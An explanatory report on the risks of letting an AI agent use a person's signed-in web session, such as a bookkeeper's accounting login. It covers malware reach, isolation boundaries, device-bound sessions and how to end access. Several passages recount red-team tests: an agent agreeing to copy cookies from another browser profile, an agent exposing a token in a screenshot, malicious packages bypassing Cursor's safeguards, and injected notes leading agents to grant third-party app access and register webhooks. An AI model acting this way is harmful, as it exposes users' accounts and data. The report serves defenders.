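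A payment caused by prompt injection is harder to classify. The consumer gave access to the agent but never to the fraudster who planted the instruction. One could say the fraudster initiated the transfer without authority, or that the agent initiated it with access the consumer had provided. The definition doesn't settle which. In the Tom's Guide interview, Bhargava called responsibility for an agent's costly mistakes an open question.

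Although parts of the exception are unclear, it stops protecting the bank against later transfers once the consumer tells the bank that the other party's access has ended. Someone who finds an unexpected payment should therefore immediately tell the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, and also sign the agent out.

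## What other software on the machine can reach

Other programs on the computer can also use the bookkeeper's session. A browser keeps its cookies in files and memory that belong to the user account it runs under on the computer, and other programs in that account generally have the same permissions as the browser. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, states that browsers generally can't protect stored login data from software with the same permissions.

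Suppose one of the bookkeeper's bank statements is in an unusual format. The agent finds a package that can read the format, then installs and runs it from the terminal. The package converts the statement correctly, but its author also included code that looks for signed-in browsers. The bookkeeper's accounts are now exposed, even though the model followed no hidden instruction and did what the bookkeeper wanted.

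### Three exposures

Malicious software on the agent's machine can take advantage of a login in three ways:

- It can use the session in place. The software makes the browser on the agent's machine open accounting pages or change records, and the browser attaches the cookie. The requests come from the same machine and internet address as the agent's own. This works only while the software is running and the session is open.
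- It can copy the session to another machine. Someone elsewhere loads the cookie into their own browser and continues as the bookkeeper, even after the agent's machine has shut down.
- It can read secrets. These include the password and code as the bookkeeper types them, and any passwords, API keys or authenticator seeds stored on the machine. A stolen password or seed can stay useful long after the session ends.

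A secure sign-in form or a pause in screenshots keeps the password from the model but doesn't protect it from other programs on the same machine, because the password still passes through the browser there.

Encrypting the browser's files offers limited protection because the browser has to be able to decrypt them. In Google's announcement *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system once sophisticated malware has access to the machine. Google introduced extra encryption for Chrome's stored data in 2024. Malware developers quickly found ways around it, according to *Signing in without actually signing in*, a September 2026 report by Okta, which sells identity products.

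### Boundaries between the software and the session

A package, a terminal command and a local *tool server* (a program that gives the agent extra functions, such as a database search) are all ordinary programs. An extension runs inside the browser, and what it can reach depends on the permissions it received at installation. The table shows whether malicious software on one side of a boundary can usually reach the bookkeeper's session on the other.

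| What separates them | Can a malicious extension reach the session? | Can a malicious package, command or local tool server? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tabs | Yes, if it has permission for the accounting site | Yes, because tabs don't restrict programs outside the browser |
| Browser profiles | No, unless someone installs it in both | Usually, if both profiles are in one system account |
| System accounts | No | Only with administrator rights, shared files or a security flaw |
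| Containers | No | Only through shared folders, shared controls or a security flaw |
| Virtual machines | No | Only through a network connection to the browser's controls, or a rare flaw in the virtual machine software |

A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so a flaw in one system's core doesn't directly give an attacker access to the other.

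These boundaries protect a session only from software on the other side of them. In the bookkeeper's example, the browser, the terminal and the new package are all inside one virtual machine, and probably in one system account. The virtual machine keeps the package away from the bookkeeper's laptop, but not from the accounting session. A provider can therefore truthfully advertise an isolated machine for every agent without protecting the login from other software on that machine.

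Creating a fresh browser profile for an agent doesn't guarantee that it can't use a person's existing logins. Each profile has its own cookies, but the agent may try to copy cookies from another. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe testing a similar setup at Okta. They asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to search X. The computer had a browser signed in to a test X account, but the agent opened its own isolated Chrome profile, which had no login. When someone suggested copying the signed-in browser's cookies into its own, the agent agreed and tried.

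The agent was willing to make the attempt, which failed for technical reasons. A separate profile is not designed to stop a program that has permission to read the other profile's files. A separate system account is better, because the operating system checks permissions each time a program opens a file. The account needs to be one without administrator rights.

### A package that the agent installs itself

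NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a test that its researchers presented in August 2025. They created a fake software project and used a second account to propose a change that added a package with hidden code. When a user asked the coding agent Cursor to review proposed changes, Cursor installed the package to test them. The hidden code ran during installation and gave the researchers control of the machine.

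Cursor had already refused a more obvious version, in which a bug report asked it to download and run code, so its safeguards worked when the malicious command was in plain view. The package got past them because installing packages is a normal part of reviewing software. The test is more than a year old and used a single invented project, so the same trick may no longer work on Cursor, but a model still can't judge code it hasn't read.

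NVIDIA recommends that developers assume prompt injection will succeed. If an agent has to work without supervision, it should run in a separate virtual machine with limited network access and little access to company or user data. NVIDIA considers a container less effective.

Cursor's cloud agents have their own virtual machines and run every terminal command without asking. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that an attacker could exploit this through prompt injection to make an agent upload code to a malicious website. Cursor's foreground agent requires approval for every command, so the person can refuse, but few bookkeepers could tell from a package's name whether it is safe.

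### Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft published guidance on OpenClaw for companies. It recommended treating the agent as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and not running it on an ordinary work or personal computer. OpenClaw users can add *skills*, downloadable extensions that may contain code, and Microsoft considers installing one equivalent to installing privileged software. It describes a plausible attack:

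1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill in OpenClaw's public registry.
2. A developer installs it, or the agent does so without asking.
3. The skill looks for tokens, stored logins and the files that contain the agent's standing instructions.
4. The attacker uses the tokens through normal interfaces, so the activity resembles legitimate automation.
5. The attacker changes a scheduled task or setting to keep control.

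Microsoft cites public reports of malicious skills in registries, but the full sequence is a scenario and not an incident it investigated.

Microsoft advises companies that still want to try OpenClaw to run it on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer. It also recommends using accounts created only for the agent and data that isn't sensitive, limiting outbound connections, regularly checking the agent's saved instructions and frequently rebuilding the machine.

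By this standard, the bookkeeper shouldn't sign in to the firm's accounts on an OpenClaw machine, even an isolated one, because the accounting login belongs to a person and gives access to sensitive data. Rebuilding the machine would remove a malicious skill, but it wouldn't invalidate a session that the skill had already copied.

Microsoft wrote the guidance for a self-hosted agent with limited security controls. On a managed service, the provider installs the updates and restricts what runs on the machine, so the risk may be lower. The bookkeeper usually can't check how well the provider does this.

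### AutoJack: from a web page to the whole machine

A web page can't normally start programs on the computer that displays it. In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack it named AutoJack, which used an agent's browser to get around this limit. The attack targeted AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building prototype agents. The tool included a local service, a program that accepts connections from other software on the same machine.

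1. An agent on the developer's machine opens an attacker's page, for instance to summarise it.
2. A script on the page connects to AutoGen Studio's local service.
3. The service accepts the connection because it appears to come from the same machine. It doesn't ask for a login, even if the developer has turned on authentication elsewhere in AutoGen Studio.
4. The script's request names a program, and the service starts that program under the developer's account.

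Microsoft demonstrated this by opening the Windows calculator. An attacker could have started a different program, with access to whatever the developer's account could reach, including signed-in browsers. Once the agent has opened the page, the script carries out the rest of the attack whether or not the model follows any text on it, so training the model to resist prompt injection would give no protection at that stage.

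The service checked which website a connection came from. Microsoft says this check would have stopped the same page in a person's own browser, but doesn't fully explain why the agent's browser passed it in the demonstration.

The attack worked only if a developer had built AutoGen Studio from its source code during a limited period, ran a browsing agent on the same machine and had that agent open the attacker's page. The vulnerable service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the maintainers have since fixed the code. AutoJack is good evidence that this kind of attack is possible, but it is not evidence that many people were exposed to it.

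TechIntelPro's *Oasis Security exposes OpenClaw AI agent hijack flaw* reports a similar problem in OpenClaw, where a page in an unrelated browser tab could take control of an agent running on the same computer.

Browsers are starting to restrict these connections. Since version 147, released in April 2026, Microsoft Edge has asked for permission before a website opens one to a local address. The prompt should help a person at a laptop, but an agent might approve it just to continue its task. Developers can protect themselves more dependably by following Microsoft's advice to require a login for every local service and to run the agent's browser in a different system account, container or virtual machine from their own work.

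### Hidden from the model but still on the machine

Programs often receive passwords and API keys through *environment variables*, named values that a program gets when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts in turn. Cursor offers three ways to supply a secret, and they differ in who can read it:

| Cursor's name for it | Can the model see it? | Is it on the machine while the agent works? |
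|---|---|---|
| Environment Variable | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime Secret | Cursor redacts it from command results, chat and saved code | Yes, as an environment variable |
| Build Secret | No | No, only while Cursor builds the machine's software |

A Runtime Secret stops the model from accidentally repeating an API key in the chat, but a malicious package can still receive the real value when it starts. Cursor notes that people who use the terminal on the agent's machine can also see these secrets. A Build Secret is safer because it is removed before the agent begins work, so the agent can't use it for the task either.

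Redaction can miss secrets in pictures. Kirk and Daly simulated an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account that a user relied on to control OpenClaw. They asked the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to retrieve a login token but not show it in the chat, saying that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a terminal window on the computer instead. They then reset the agent, so it no longer remembered doing this, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent one to the chat with the token visible.

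The setup was unusually favourable to the attacker, who could give the agent orders directly. But Cursor's agents also produce screenshots, and Cursor doesn't mention them in its list of what it redacts.

The exposure from tool servers also depends on where the secret is kept. Cursor recommends running the tool server outside the agent's virtual machine. The agent then sends its request to Cursor's own servers, which add the login and pass the request on, so the login is never on the machine. If the tool server runs inside the virtual machine instead, the agent can read the server's settings and environment variables.

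Running the tool outside the agent's computer protects the login from theft, but a misled agent can still call the tool and misuse any function it offers.

### Browser controls and signed-in tools

Agent software often operates the browser through an automation interface such as the Chrome DevTools Protocol. Any other program that can connect to it may be able to read pages, click buttons and request cookies without access to the browser's files. Developers should restrict which programs can connect, even if the browser runs in a separate system account.

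Putting the browser on its own machine helps, but the agent's script still has to control it remotely. The script usually does this with an address and an API key, which developers often store in environment variables. A malicious package installed alongside the script could use them to operate the bookkeeper's browser without running on the browser's machine.

Command-line tools create a less obvious risk because many stay logged in after the first use. If someone signs in to a cloud storage tool on the agent's machine, any program running under the same system account can usually use the tool as that person. The bookkeeper might never think of this access as part of the browser task.

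An agent can also use an approval that the user gave earlier to get passwords from a password store. In another of Kirk and Daly's tests, a user had chosen "always allow" for certain items in the Mac's built-in password store. The OpenClaw agent could later retrieve a Wi-Fi password from the store and send it to an attacker. Kirk and Daly still regard such a store as much safer than OpenClaw's configuration file, which isn't encrypted and can be read by the agent.

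Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that, according to Google, attackers now search the configuration files of AI development tools as well as browsers. It also describes a theft from METR, an AI research group. An attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent, asked the agent for the API key for its model, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits would have been worth about $600,000.

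### The trade in stolen AI sessions

Copying sessions is already an established criminal business. *Infostealers* are malicious programs that collect passwords, cookies and keys from infected computers, and criminals sell the results in bundles. Okta examined one bundle that someone released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It contained data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, including login tokens for these services:

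| Provider | Different tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens of another type, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 API keys for AI services that still worked.

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines contained AI-related session tokens, but this depends on including Google, whose tokens were on 71% of the machines. Google uses the same login for Gmail, Gemini and its other services, so many of those people may never have used its AI products. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. Some tokens that hadn't expired may also no longer have worked, because the provider or the user's employer could have cancelled the session.

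The infected machines seem to have been ordinary computers. One belonged to someone who had downloaded a doctored copy of a video game. The sources for this report don't show how often criminals infect the machines that agents use.

Malware on a person's own computer matters for handover because the person's account with the agent's provider can give access to the agent's browser. If the bookkeeper's laptop has an infostealer, a criminal could copy the session for the AI service and start a new task there. If the cloud browser is still signed in to the accounting site, the criminal could try to have the agent use the site, without obtaining its cookie. The bookkeeper should therefore protect the login to the AI service at least as carefully as the login to the accounts.

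Some companies accept logins only from a list of approved internet addresses, which can stop a copied session from working elsewhere. This restriction doesn't stop misuse from an approved machine. In one attack described in Google's report, the criminals worked from inside the victim's cloud systems, so their requests came from legitimate addresses.

### What each control protects against

This table covers malicious software other than the agent. In every row, the agent can still misuse the session while working in the browser.

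| Control | Using the session in place | Copying it to another machine | Reading secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machine for the browser | Mostly, if other software can't reach the browser's controls | Mostly, with the same condition | Protects what the person types there, but not secrets on other machines |
| Separate system accounts | Mostly, if the software has no administrator rights | Mostly | Mostly, except for shared files |
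| Fewer installed tools | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| Outbound network allowlist | No | Sometimes | Can't stop the reading, but sometimes stops the sending |
| Secrets added by an outside proxy | No | Yes, for the secrets the proxy holds | Yes for those secrets, no for a typed password |
| Device-bound session | No | Yes, once a short-lived cookie expires | No |

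Only the measures in the first two rows do much to limit all three exposures, because they keep malicious software away from the browser altogether. For the bookkeeper, a browser machine with no terminal and no extra packages would work best. The agent could convert an occasional bank statement on a second machine that has never been used for a login, then upload the result.

Removing tools takes little effort and is worth doing, but an agent with a terminal can work around a missing tool. In one OpenClaw test, Kirk and Daly gave the agent no browser, and it decided to reach the website with a command-line program instead. Removing the terminal would restrict the agent more than removing individual packages.

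Cursor recommends the outside proxy for tool servers. It suits API keys, which a program can add to each request. It is harder to apply to a handover, because the person types a password into the browser and the accounting site sends a cookie back to the same browser.

### Why an allowlist can still let data out

An outbound allowlist names the internet addresses that the machine may contact. If the malicious package tries to send a cookie straight to its author's server, the connection fails. Cursor's cloud agents can contact any address by default, but a user or administrator can restrict them to Cursor's standard list plus chosen sites, or to chosen sites only.

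Even the strictest mode allows connections to Cursor's own services and to code-hosting providers. The allowlist checks only which site receives the data, and anyone can get an account on a large code-hosting site. A package might therefore be able to send stolen data to the attacker's account there.

Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos to one Amazon storage address, which a firm with an allowlist has to permit. Cursor warns against permitting every Amazon storage address in the region instead, because other Amazon customers control some of them. An agent misled by prompt injection could send the firm's data to one of those addresses.

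An allowlist with a single entry can fail too. Suppose the bookkeeper's machine can contact only the accounting site. Many such sites can email an invoice or a report to any address. Software on the machine could use the signed-in session to have the site email the customer list to an attacker, without the machine ever contacting a forbidden address. To prevent this, the firm would need to restrict exports and outgoing email within the accounting site itself.

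Administrators should also check which network setting applies. In Cursor, a user's own setting can override the team's default unless the administrator locks it, and only Enterprise customers can lock it.

### How a device-bound session works

Device binding makes a copied cookie useless after a few minutes. The version that browsers are now adopting is called Device Bound Session Credentials. Lock (2026), in *Understanding Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, and Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, set out the process:

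1. The person signs in as usual. The site's response invites the browser to bind the session.
2. The browser creates a pair of keys. On Windows, Chrome keeps the private key in a security chip called a TPM. On a Mac, it uses Apple's Secure Enclave. Neither lets software export the key.
3. The browser sends the public key to the site, with a signature that proves it holds the private one. The site stores the public key with the session.
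4. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
5. When the cookie is about to expire, the browser contacts the site again. The site sends a random challenge, and the browser signs it with the private key.
6. The site checks the signature and issues a new short-lived cookie. If the signature is missing or wrong, it can refuse.

Report URI, a website-monitoring service, uses cookies that last five minutes. If the accounting site did the same and issued a cookie at 9:00, a thief who copied it at 9:02 could use it elsewhere until 9:05, but couldn't renew it because the thief's computer couldn't sign the next challenge. With an ordinary cookie, the thief might have access for the rest of the bookkeeper's 30 days.

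Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft for the Google sessions that have this protection, but they give no figures.

### Which browsers and sites support it

A site has to add device binding, and the person's browser has to support it. Delitz checked the browsers on 3 October 2026:

| Browser | Support |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Yes |
| Chrome on a Mac | Yes, in a gradual rollout |
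| Edge | Microsoft lists it from version 147, without naming the operating systems |
| Safari | None announced |
| Firefox | None, and Mozilla opposes the proposal |
| Chrome or Edge on Linux, Android or iOS | No |

Having a recent version of Chrome on a Mac does not guarantee that Device Bound Session Credentials will work. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google had placed the browser being tested in a comparison group with the necessary key service turned off.

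Few sites offer device binding so far. In May 2026, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* announced it as the default for its business accounts in Chrome on Windows. Report URI began offering it at every login on 1 September. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that 67.7% of active sessions were using it three weeks later. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so an accounting site would probably see a different share.

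In November, the web-hosting company Vercel began its own slow rollout of login sessions tied to devices. Help Net Security's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026) quotes its technology chief as saying that special cases, such as apps connected to an account, took a lot of work.

If the browser doesn't support binding, the site can fall back to an ordinary cookie. The person sees no warning either way. Google's developer guide *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* adds that Chrome can fall back to a long-lived cookie during some errors if the site still keeps one. If the site accepts that cookie on its own, a thief could use a copy of it, so developers need to design the fallback carefully.

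Agent machines are unlikely to benefit much from device-bound sessions. Many run Linux, which has no production support for them, and the desktop in Anthropic's documentation comes with Firefox. Google is exploring software keys for devices without security hardware, but malware could copy these more easily. The bookkeeper may have a device-bound session on a Windows laptop but get an ordinary cookie when signing in to the same site on the agent's machine.

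### Why binding doesn't stop use on the machine itself

Device binding proves that the browser can still use a key on the original machine, but it doesn't identify the program that caused the request. If the malicious package makes the agent's browser change a supplier's record, the browser still signs the next challenge and the site renews the cookie. W3C acknowledges that an attacker on the device can still use the session, and that any program running as the user will probably be able to request signatures.

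This is still an improvement for the site and the user. The attacker has to keep working on the machine, where security software is more likely to notice, and loses access when the machine shuts down. An attacker who has copied an ordinary cookie can use it from another computer, even after the machine shuts down.

Handover creates a further weakness because the machine is often already in use when the person signs in. W3C warns that binding can fail if malicious software interferes with the browser when the session begins. The software could bind the session to a key the attacker controls, letting the attacker renew the session from another machine. Malware often reaches a laptop after its owner has signed in to most sites, but on the agent's machine, the package from the bank statement task may have been running for an hour before the agent reaches the accounting site and asks for a login.

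The bookkeeper can reduce this risk by signing in on a newly started machine, before the agent installs anything. If the agent has already installed software from an unfamiliar source, it is safer to refuse the login request and start again on a clean machine.

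## How long access lasts and who else receives it

Signing in on a clean machine protects the bookkeeper's session at the start, but the session can stay open long after the agent finishes matching invoices. While it is open, anyone who gains access to that browser or a saved copy of it, even weeks later, can also get into the accounts.

### A 30-second code and a 30-day session

Suppose the matching takes the agent ten minutes. The bookkeeper's handover then involves five lifetimes:

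| | Lasts, in the example | Compared with the code | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | 30 seconds | 1 | The accounting site |
| Control link | 5 minutes | 10 times as long | The browser host or the developer |
| Task | 10 minutes | 20 times | The bookkeeper and the agent |
| Machine | 40 minutes | 80 times | The machine's provider |
| Site's session | 30 days | 86,400 times | The accounting site |

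In this example, the link expires after 30 seconds, Cloudflare's default limit, and the machine resets after 30 idle minutes. The login session lasts 30 days, 86,400 times as long as the link. The agent's task takes 10 minutes, so 99.98% of the session comes after the agent has finished.

If nobody copies the cookie and the provider erases the browser, the rest of the 30-day session is harmless. But the shorter time limits can be falsely reassuring. Within an hour, the code and the link have expired, the agent has finished and the machine is gone, yet the accounting site would still accept a copy of the cookie.

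Browser Use warns developers that login sessions last for months on some sites and expire daily on others. Microsoft's default for Entra ID, the sign-in service that many companies use for work accounts, is a rolling 90-day window, so regular use can keep extending the session.

### Products that keep the login

A saved browser profile holds the cookies and site data from one browser, so that another browser can load them and start already signed in. In AWS's *Using browser profiles*, a guide to its AgentCore service, the developer signs in once, saves the profile with a separate command and loads it into later browsers. Other products save the login automatically, or copy the machine's whole disk:

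| Product | What it keeps | For how long | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Work | Cookies and signed-in sessions | Until the session expires or the user clears it | The user doesn't have to sign in for every task |
| AWS AgentCore profile | Cookies and local storage | Until the developer deletes it, though the cookies expire on the site's schedule | Faster setup and no repeated logins |
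| Browser Use profile | Cookies, local storage and login state | No limit stated for the profile, and the site sets the cookies' expiry | Later browsers start logged in |
| Devin saved profile | Browser data, without saved passwords | No limit stated for the copy, and the site sets the cookies' expiry | Nobody has to repeat a login that is hard to automate |
| Cursor disk snapshot | An encrypted copy of the machine's disk | 90 days after the last use | The agent can resume without repeating the setup |

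According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, saved cookies would not allow signed-in browsing in ChatGPT's cloud browser at launch. The login now persists by default, and OpenAI sets no time limit of its own.

AWS's separate save command is a better design for a one-off task, because the login is saved only if someone chooses to save it. Browser profiles are meant for heavier use, though. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) describes customers who run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day, and says profiles cut setup time from minutes to tens of seconds. Several browsers can load one profile at once. Each keeps the state it started with, so deleting the profile probably doesn't sign out browsers that have already loaded it.

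A Browser Use profile keeps the login after the live browser closes, so closing the browser doesn't by itself end access. Browser Use also suggests syncing an existing login from the person's own computer as the fastest setup. This avoids the handover but puts a second copy of the login in the cloud.

Users can't delete Cursor's snapshots on demand. The 90-day limit restarts each time an agent starts from a snapshot, so a snapshot used once a month never expires. An older copy of Cursor's page listed the limit as 30 days, so the current figure is worth checking.

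A snapshot copies the disk, so it may well contain the browser's cookies if someone signed in to a website on that machine. Cursor doesn't say it excludes them. The bookkeeper's 30-day session would expire before the snapshot, but a downloaded customer list would still be in the snapshot. Deleting the agent's conversation, which Cursor keeps indefinitely by default, doesn't delete the snapshot.

### Products that discard the machine

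Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, by contrast, resets the cloud PC and returns it to a shared pool when the agent finishes or goes 30 minutes without sending a request. Microsoft's main reasons are that pooling makes the machines affordable and that a reset lets the next session start from a known state. Microsoft also discards the session on its Researcher agent's temporary machine when the user finishes. Hyperbrowser starts each browser with fresh data by default to keep sessions isolated, but developers can choose to save a profile.

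A temporary machine can run for a long time. Windows 365 for Agents has no maximum running time, and any request restarts its 30-minute idle timer. For agents that are waiting on something else, Microsoft suggests sending a small "heartbeat" request at least every half hour. If a developer adds this, the bookkeeper's browser could stay signed in for days while the agent does no work.

The reset removes the cookie from the machine, which is usually enough, but it doesn't end the session at the accounting site or disable a cookie that someone has already copied.

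Resetting between sessions is the safer default for a person's own login, but agent software that runs on the user's computer often keeps logins instead. Playwright's *Profile & State* describes a browser tool for agents that saves them automatically in an ordinary folder on the disk. But the tool gives each project its own profile, so a login made for one project doesn't carry over to the next.

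### Colleagues who inherit the login

When someone asks Devin to save a browser profile, Devin compresses the browser's data into a file and proposes adding it to the setup instructions for the whole organisation. After a person approves this once, every new session in the organisation starts with those logins.

If the bookkeeper did this, a sales assistant could start an unrelated task with an agent already signed in to the firm's accounts as the bookkeeper, and might not know it. A hostile web page that the agent read during that task could then reach the accounts too. The file covers the whole browser, so if the bookkeeper had opened their email there, it would include the email login.

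Devin's documentation warns that a saved profile can give colleagues access to the accounts signed in on it. It advises saving profiles only for accounts that everyone in the organisation may use, preferably a dedicated service account. Leaving out the saved passwords helps a little, because colleagues then can't start a new session once the old one expires, but the cookies still give them access until it does.

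Cursor's team follow-ups are a different way for one person to act through another's access. A colleague can send new instructions to an agent that someone else started, for instance to correct it while its creator is away, and the agent keeps running with its creator's secrets and credentials. Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* lists three options for administrators: only the creator can send follow-ups, colleagues can send them only to agents that a service account created, or colleagues can send them to any agent on the team. The colleague also needs their own access to the agent's code repository.

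Cursor warns that a colleague with few permissions could gain more by directing an agent that has a privileged user's secrets. It compares the setting to shared SSH keys, which give everyone who holds them the same access to a server. If the agent's creator had also signed its browser in to a website, the colleague could presumably direct the agent to use that login.

A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Cloud Agent sessions are shared across users*, describes a Slack thread in which user A asked the agent to create a ticket in Jira, a project-tracking service. User B replied in the thread and asked the agent to add a comment to the ticket, and the comment appeared under A's name. The report adds that A's original message can be deleted afterwards, which would remove part of the record.

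Cursor replied that this was intended and pointed to the settings. It didn't directly address the user's other claim, that B could do the same by opening the agent's web address even with team follow-ups off. A team that relies on that setting should test whether the claim is true.

For the bookkeeper, the middle option is the most sensible if colleagues must share an agent, because they then share an account meant for sharing rather than someone's personal access.

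### What providers say about their own staff

The companies that run these machines could also look at what is on them. Cursor's *Security overview* states that its employees do not have access to the code inside agents' virtual machines and that its security team monitors attempts to access it. The statement doesn't mention browser sessions.

OpenAI gave more detail about its withdrawn ChatGPT agent. A limited number of authorised staff and service providers could access a user's content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. OpenAI said it logged all such access. It removed deleted chats and their screenshots from its systems within 90 days.

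For the current cloud browser, OpenAI's help page refers users to their general data settings and doesn't repeat these details. None of the companies says on these pages whether its staff could use a customer's signed-in session, rather than just read content. A firm with confidential client accounts should ask about this before anyone signs in.

### Which actions end access

Stopping the agent and ending its access are separate things. This table assumes an ordinary cookie without device binding:

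| Action | The agent's browser | A copied cookie or saved profile |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | Still signed in | Still works |
| Close the browser | Signed in next time if the product saved the login | Still works |
| Clear the site's cookies in that browser | Signed out | Usually still works |
| Sign out at the site | Signed out | Stops working if the site ends the session on its server |
| Sign out of all sessions at the site | Signed out | Stops working, on the same condition |
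| Change the password | Depends on the site | Depends on the site |
| Delete the machine | Gone | Still works |

The difference comes from where the site keeps its record of the session. Many sites store a list of open sessions on the server. When the bookkeeper signs out, the site deletes the entry, and every copy of the cookie stops working at once. Other sites put the account name and an expiry time in the cookie and add a digital signature, so the server can accept it without checking a list. A copy of that cookie works until the expiry time unless the site also keeps a list of cancelled cookies. Some sites delete the browser's cookie at sign-out and do nothing on the server.

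OpenAI says that clearing a site's data in the cloud browser signs the user out of the website. This applies only to that browser, because deleting a cookie normally sends nothing to the site, which continues to treat the session as open.

Signing out on a laptop doesn't normally end the agent's access either, because each sign-in creates its own session. The bookkeeper has to sign out in the agent's browser or use the site's option to end all sessions.

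Changing the password often leaves existing sessions signed in. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025) reports tests on top-ranked websites. After a password change, only 8 of 96 sites automatically signed out every device, and 12 signed out some. After a reset through the "forgotten password" link, 7 of 109 sites signed out every device and 4 signed out some. Some sites let the user choose whether to end the other sessions. Company accounts can be stricter. According to Microsoft's *Implement session management and continuous access evaluation*, changing the password or disabling the account revokes the session in Entra ID, and an administrator can also revoke it directly.

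A company login adds a second session. If the bookkeeper reached the accounting site through single sign-on, the agent's browser is signed in to both the site and the single sign-on service. NIST points out that the two sessions end independently. If the accounting session expires first, the agent might click "Sign in with your work account" and get a new one without anyone typing a password.

The site may also set a "remember this device" cookie, which lets the browser skip the second factor next time. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) looked at sites that protect this feature with cookies alone, and lists cookie lifetimes from 2 to 400 days for one group of them. The cookie doesn't open the account by itself, but someone who also has the password could sign in without a code. The bookkeeper should leave the "remember this device" box unticked during a handover.

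### Cleaning up after the invoices

The order matters, particularly in the second step:

1. Check that the agent has finished, and cancel any scheduled run of the same task.
2. Take over the agent's browser and sign out of the accounting site. Do this before clearing any cookies, because without the cookie the browser can't tell the site which session to end. After a single sign-on login, sign out of the work account there too.
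3. On a trusted laptop, open the accounting site's security page, end all other sessions and remove the agent's browser from the trusted devices.
4. Look for new API keys, users, connected apps, webhooks and passkeys. Check the recovery email and phone number, any forwarding rules, and the suppliers' bank details.
5. Clear the accounting site's data in the agent product, and delete any saved profile that contains the login.
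6. Have the agent open the accounting site again. It should reach the login page.

If anything in the fourth step looks wrong, the bookkeeper should use the laptop to change the password and replace the authenticator, then end all sessions again. That order stops someone with the old password from signing straight back in.

The last step confirms only that the agent's browser has lost access. A developer can run a better test by saving the browser profile while signed in, signing out at the site, and then loading the saved profile into a new browser. If the new browser opens the account, the site didn't end the session on its server, so a stolen copy of the profile would also work.

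The device list on the site's security page may also mislead. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, examined such notices and activity logs at 100 popular services and found the problems named in its title. A list that shows no other devices is therefore weak evidence that nobody else is signed in, and the bookkeeper should use the "end all sessions" button even if the list looks fine.

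People can easily forget to check for connected apps and webhooks because neither appears in a list of sessions. A connected app is other software that the account holder has allowed to access the account. NIST notes that the tokens an app receives can remain valid long after the person's session has ended. A webhook is an address to which the site automatically sends information about account events, such as new bills.

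Hossen tested how easily an agent will create this kind of access. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said an access review was blocking the work. The agent followed a link, approved another company's access to the account and returned to the summary. In the other scenario, a note supplied a webhook address and the agent registered it.

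This happened in all 73 attack runs without a defence, with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the attack. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 app approvals still went through.

The site in these tests was Hossen's own and did not require a fresh login or further confirmation, so a stricter site might have stopped some of the attacks. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed the approval in its final summary as an obstacle it had cleared. Reading the agent's summary may therefore reveal some of these approvals, but checking the account's settings page is more reliable.

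### When a saved session is worth keeping

Persistent access has good uses. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of how commercial AI products remember their users, researchers had to send many prompts through ordinary web pages. They had run into lockouts during setup, so they signed in by hand, completed the CAPTCHAs and second factors within a window of about 33 minutes, and then let a program reuse the saved cookies unattended. They used invented accounts, so a stolen cookie would have exposed very little.

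Fewer prompts may also be safer. Microsoft says that asking for passwords often can backfire, because people who type them without thinking may also type them into a malicious prompt. This applies strongly to handover, where a fake request can look just like a real one. NIST similarly says that frequent prompts can lead people to use workarounds. Both sources give general advice and don't measure how people respond to requests from agents.

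NIST recommends against keeping ordinary session cookies after the browser or the machine restarts, but a saved profile does keep them. NIST makes an exception for sessions that depend on a key held by the device.

The closest measurement of the risk from persistent access covers saved approvals, not saved logins. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that remember when a user has allowed an action. An agent might save permission for one exact command, for every command that starts the same way, or for a whole tool. The study ran harmless tasks in which approving the action was reasonable, then attacked the same agent and compared the results with the same attack on an agent with no saved approvals.

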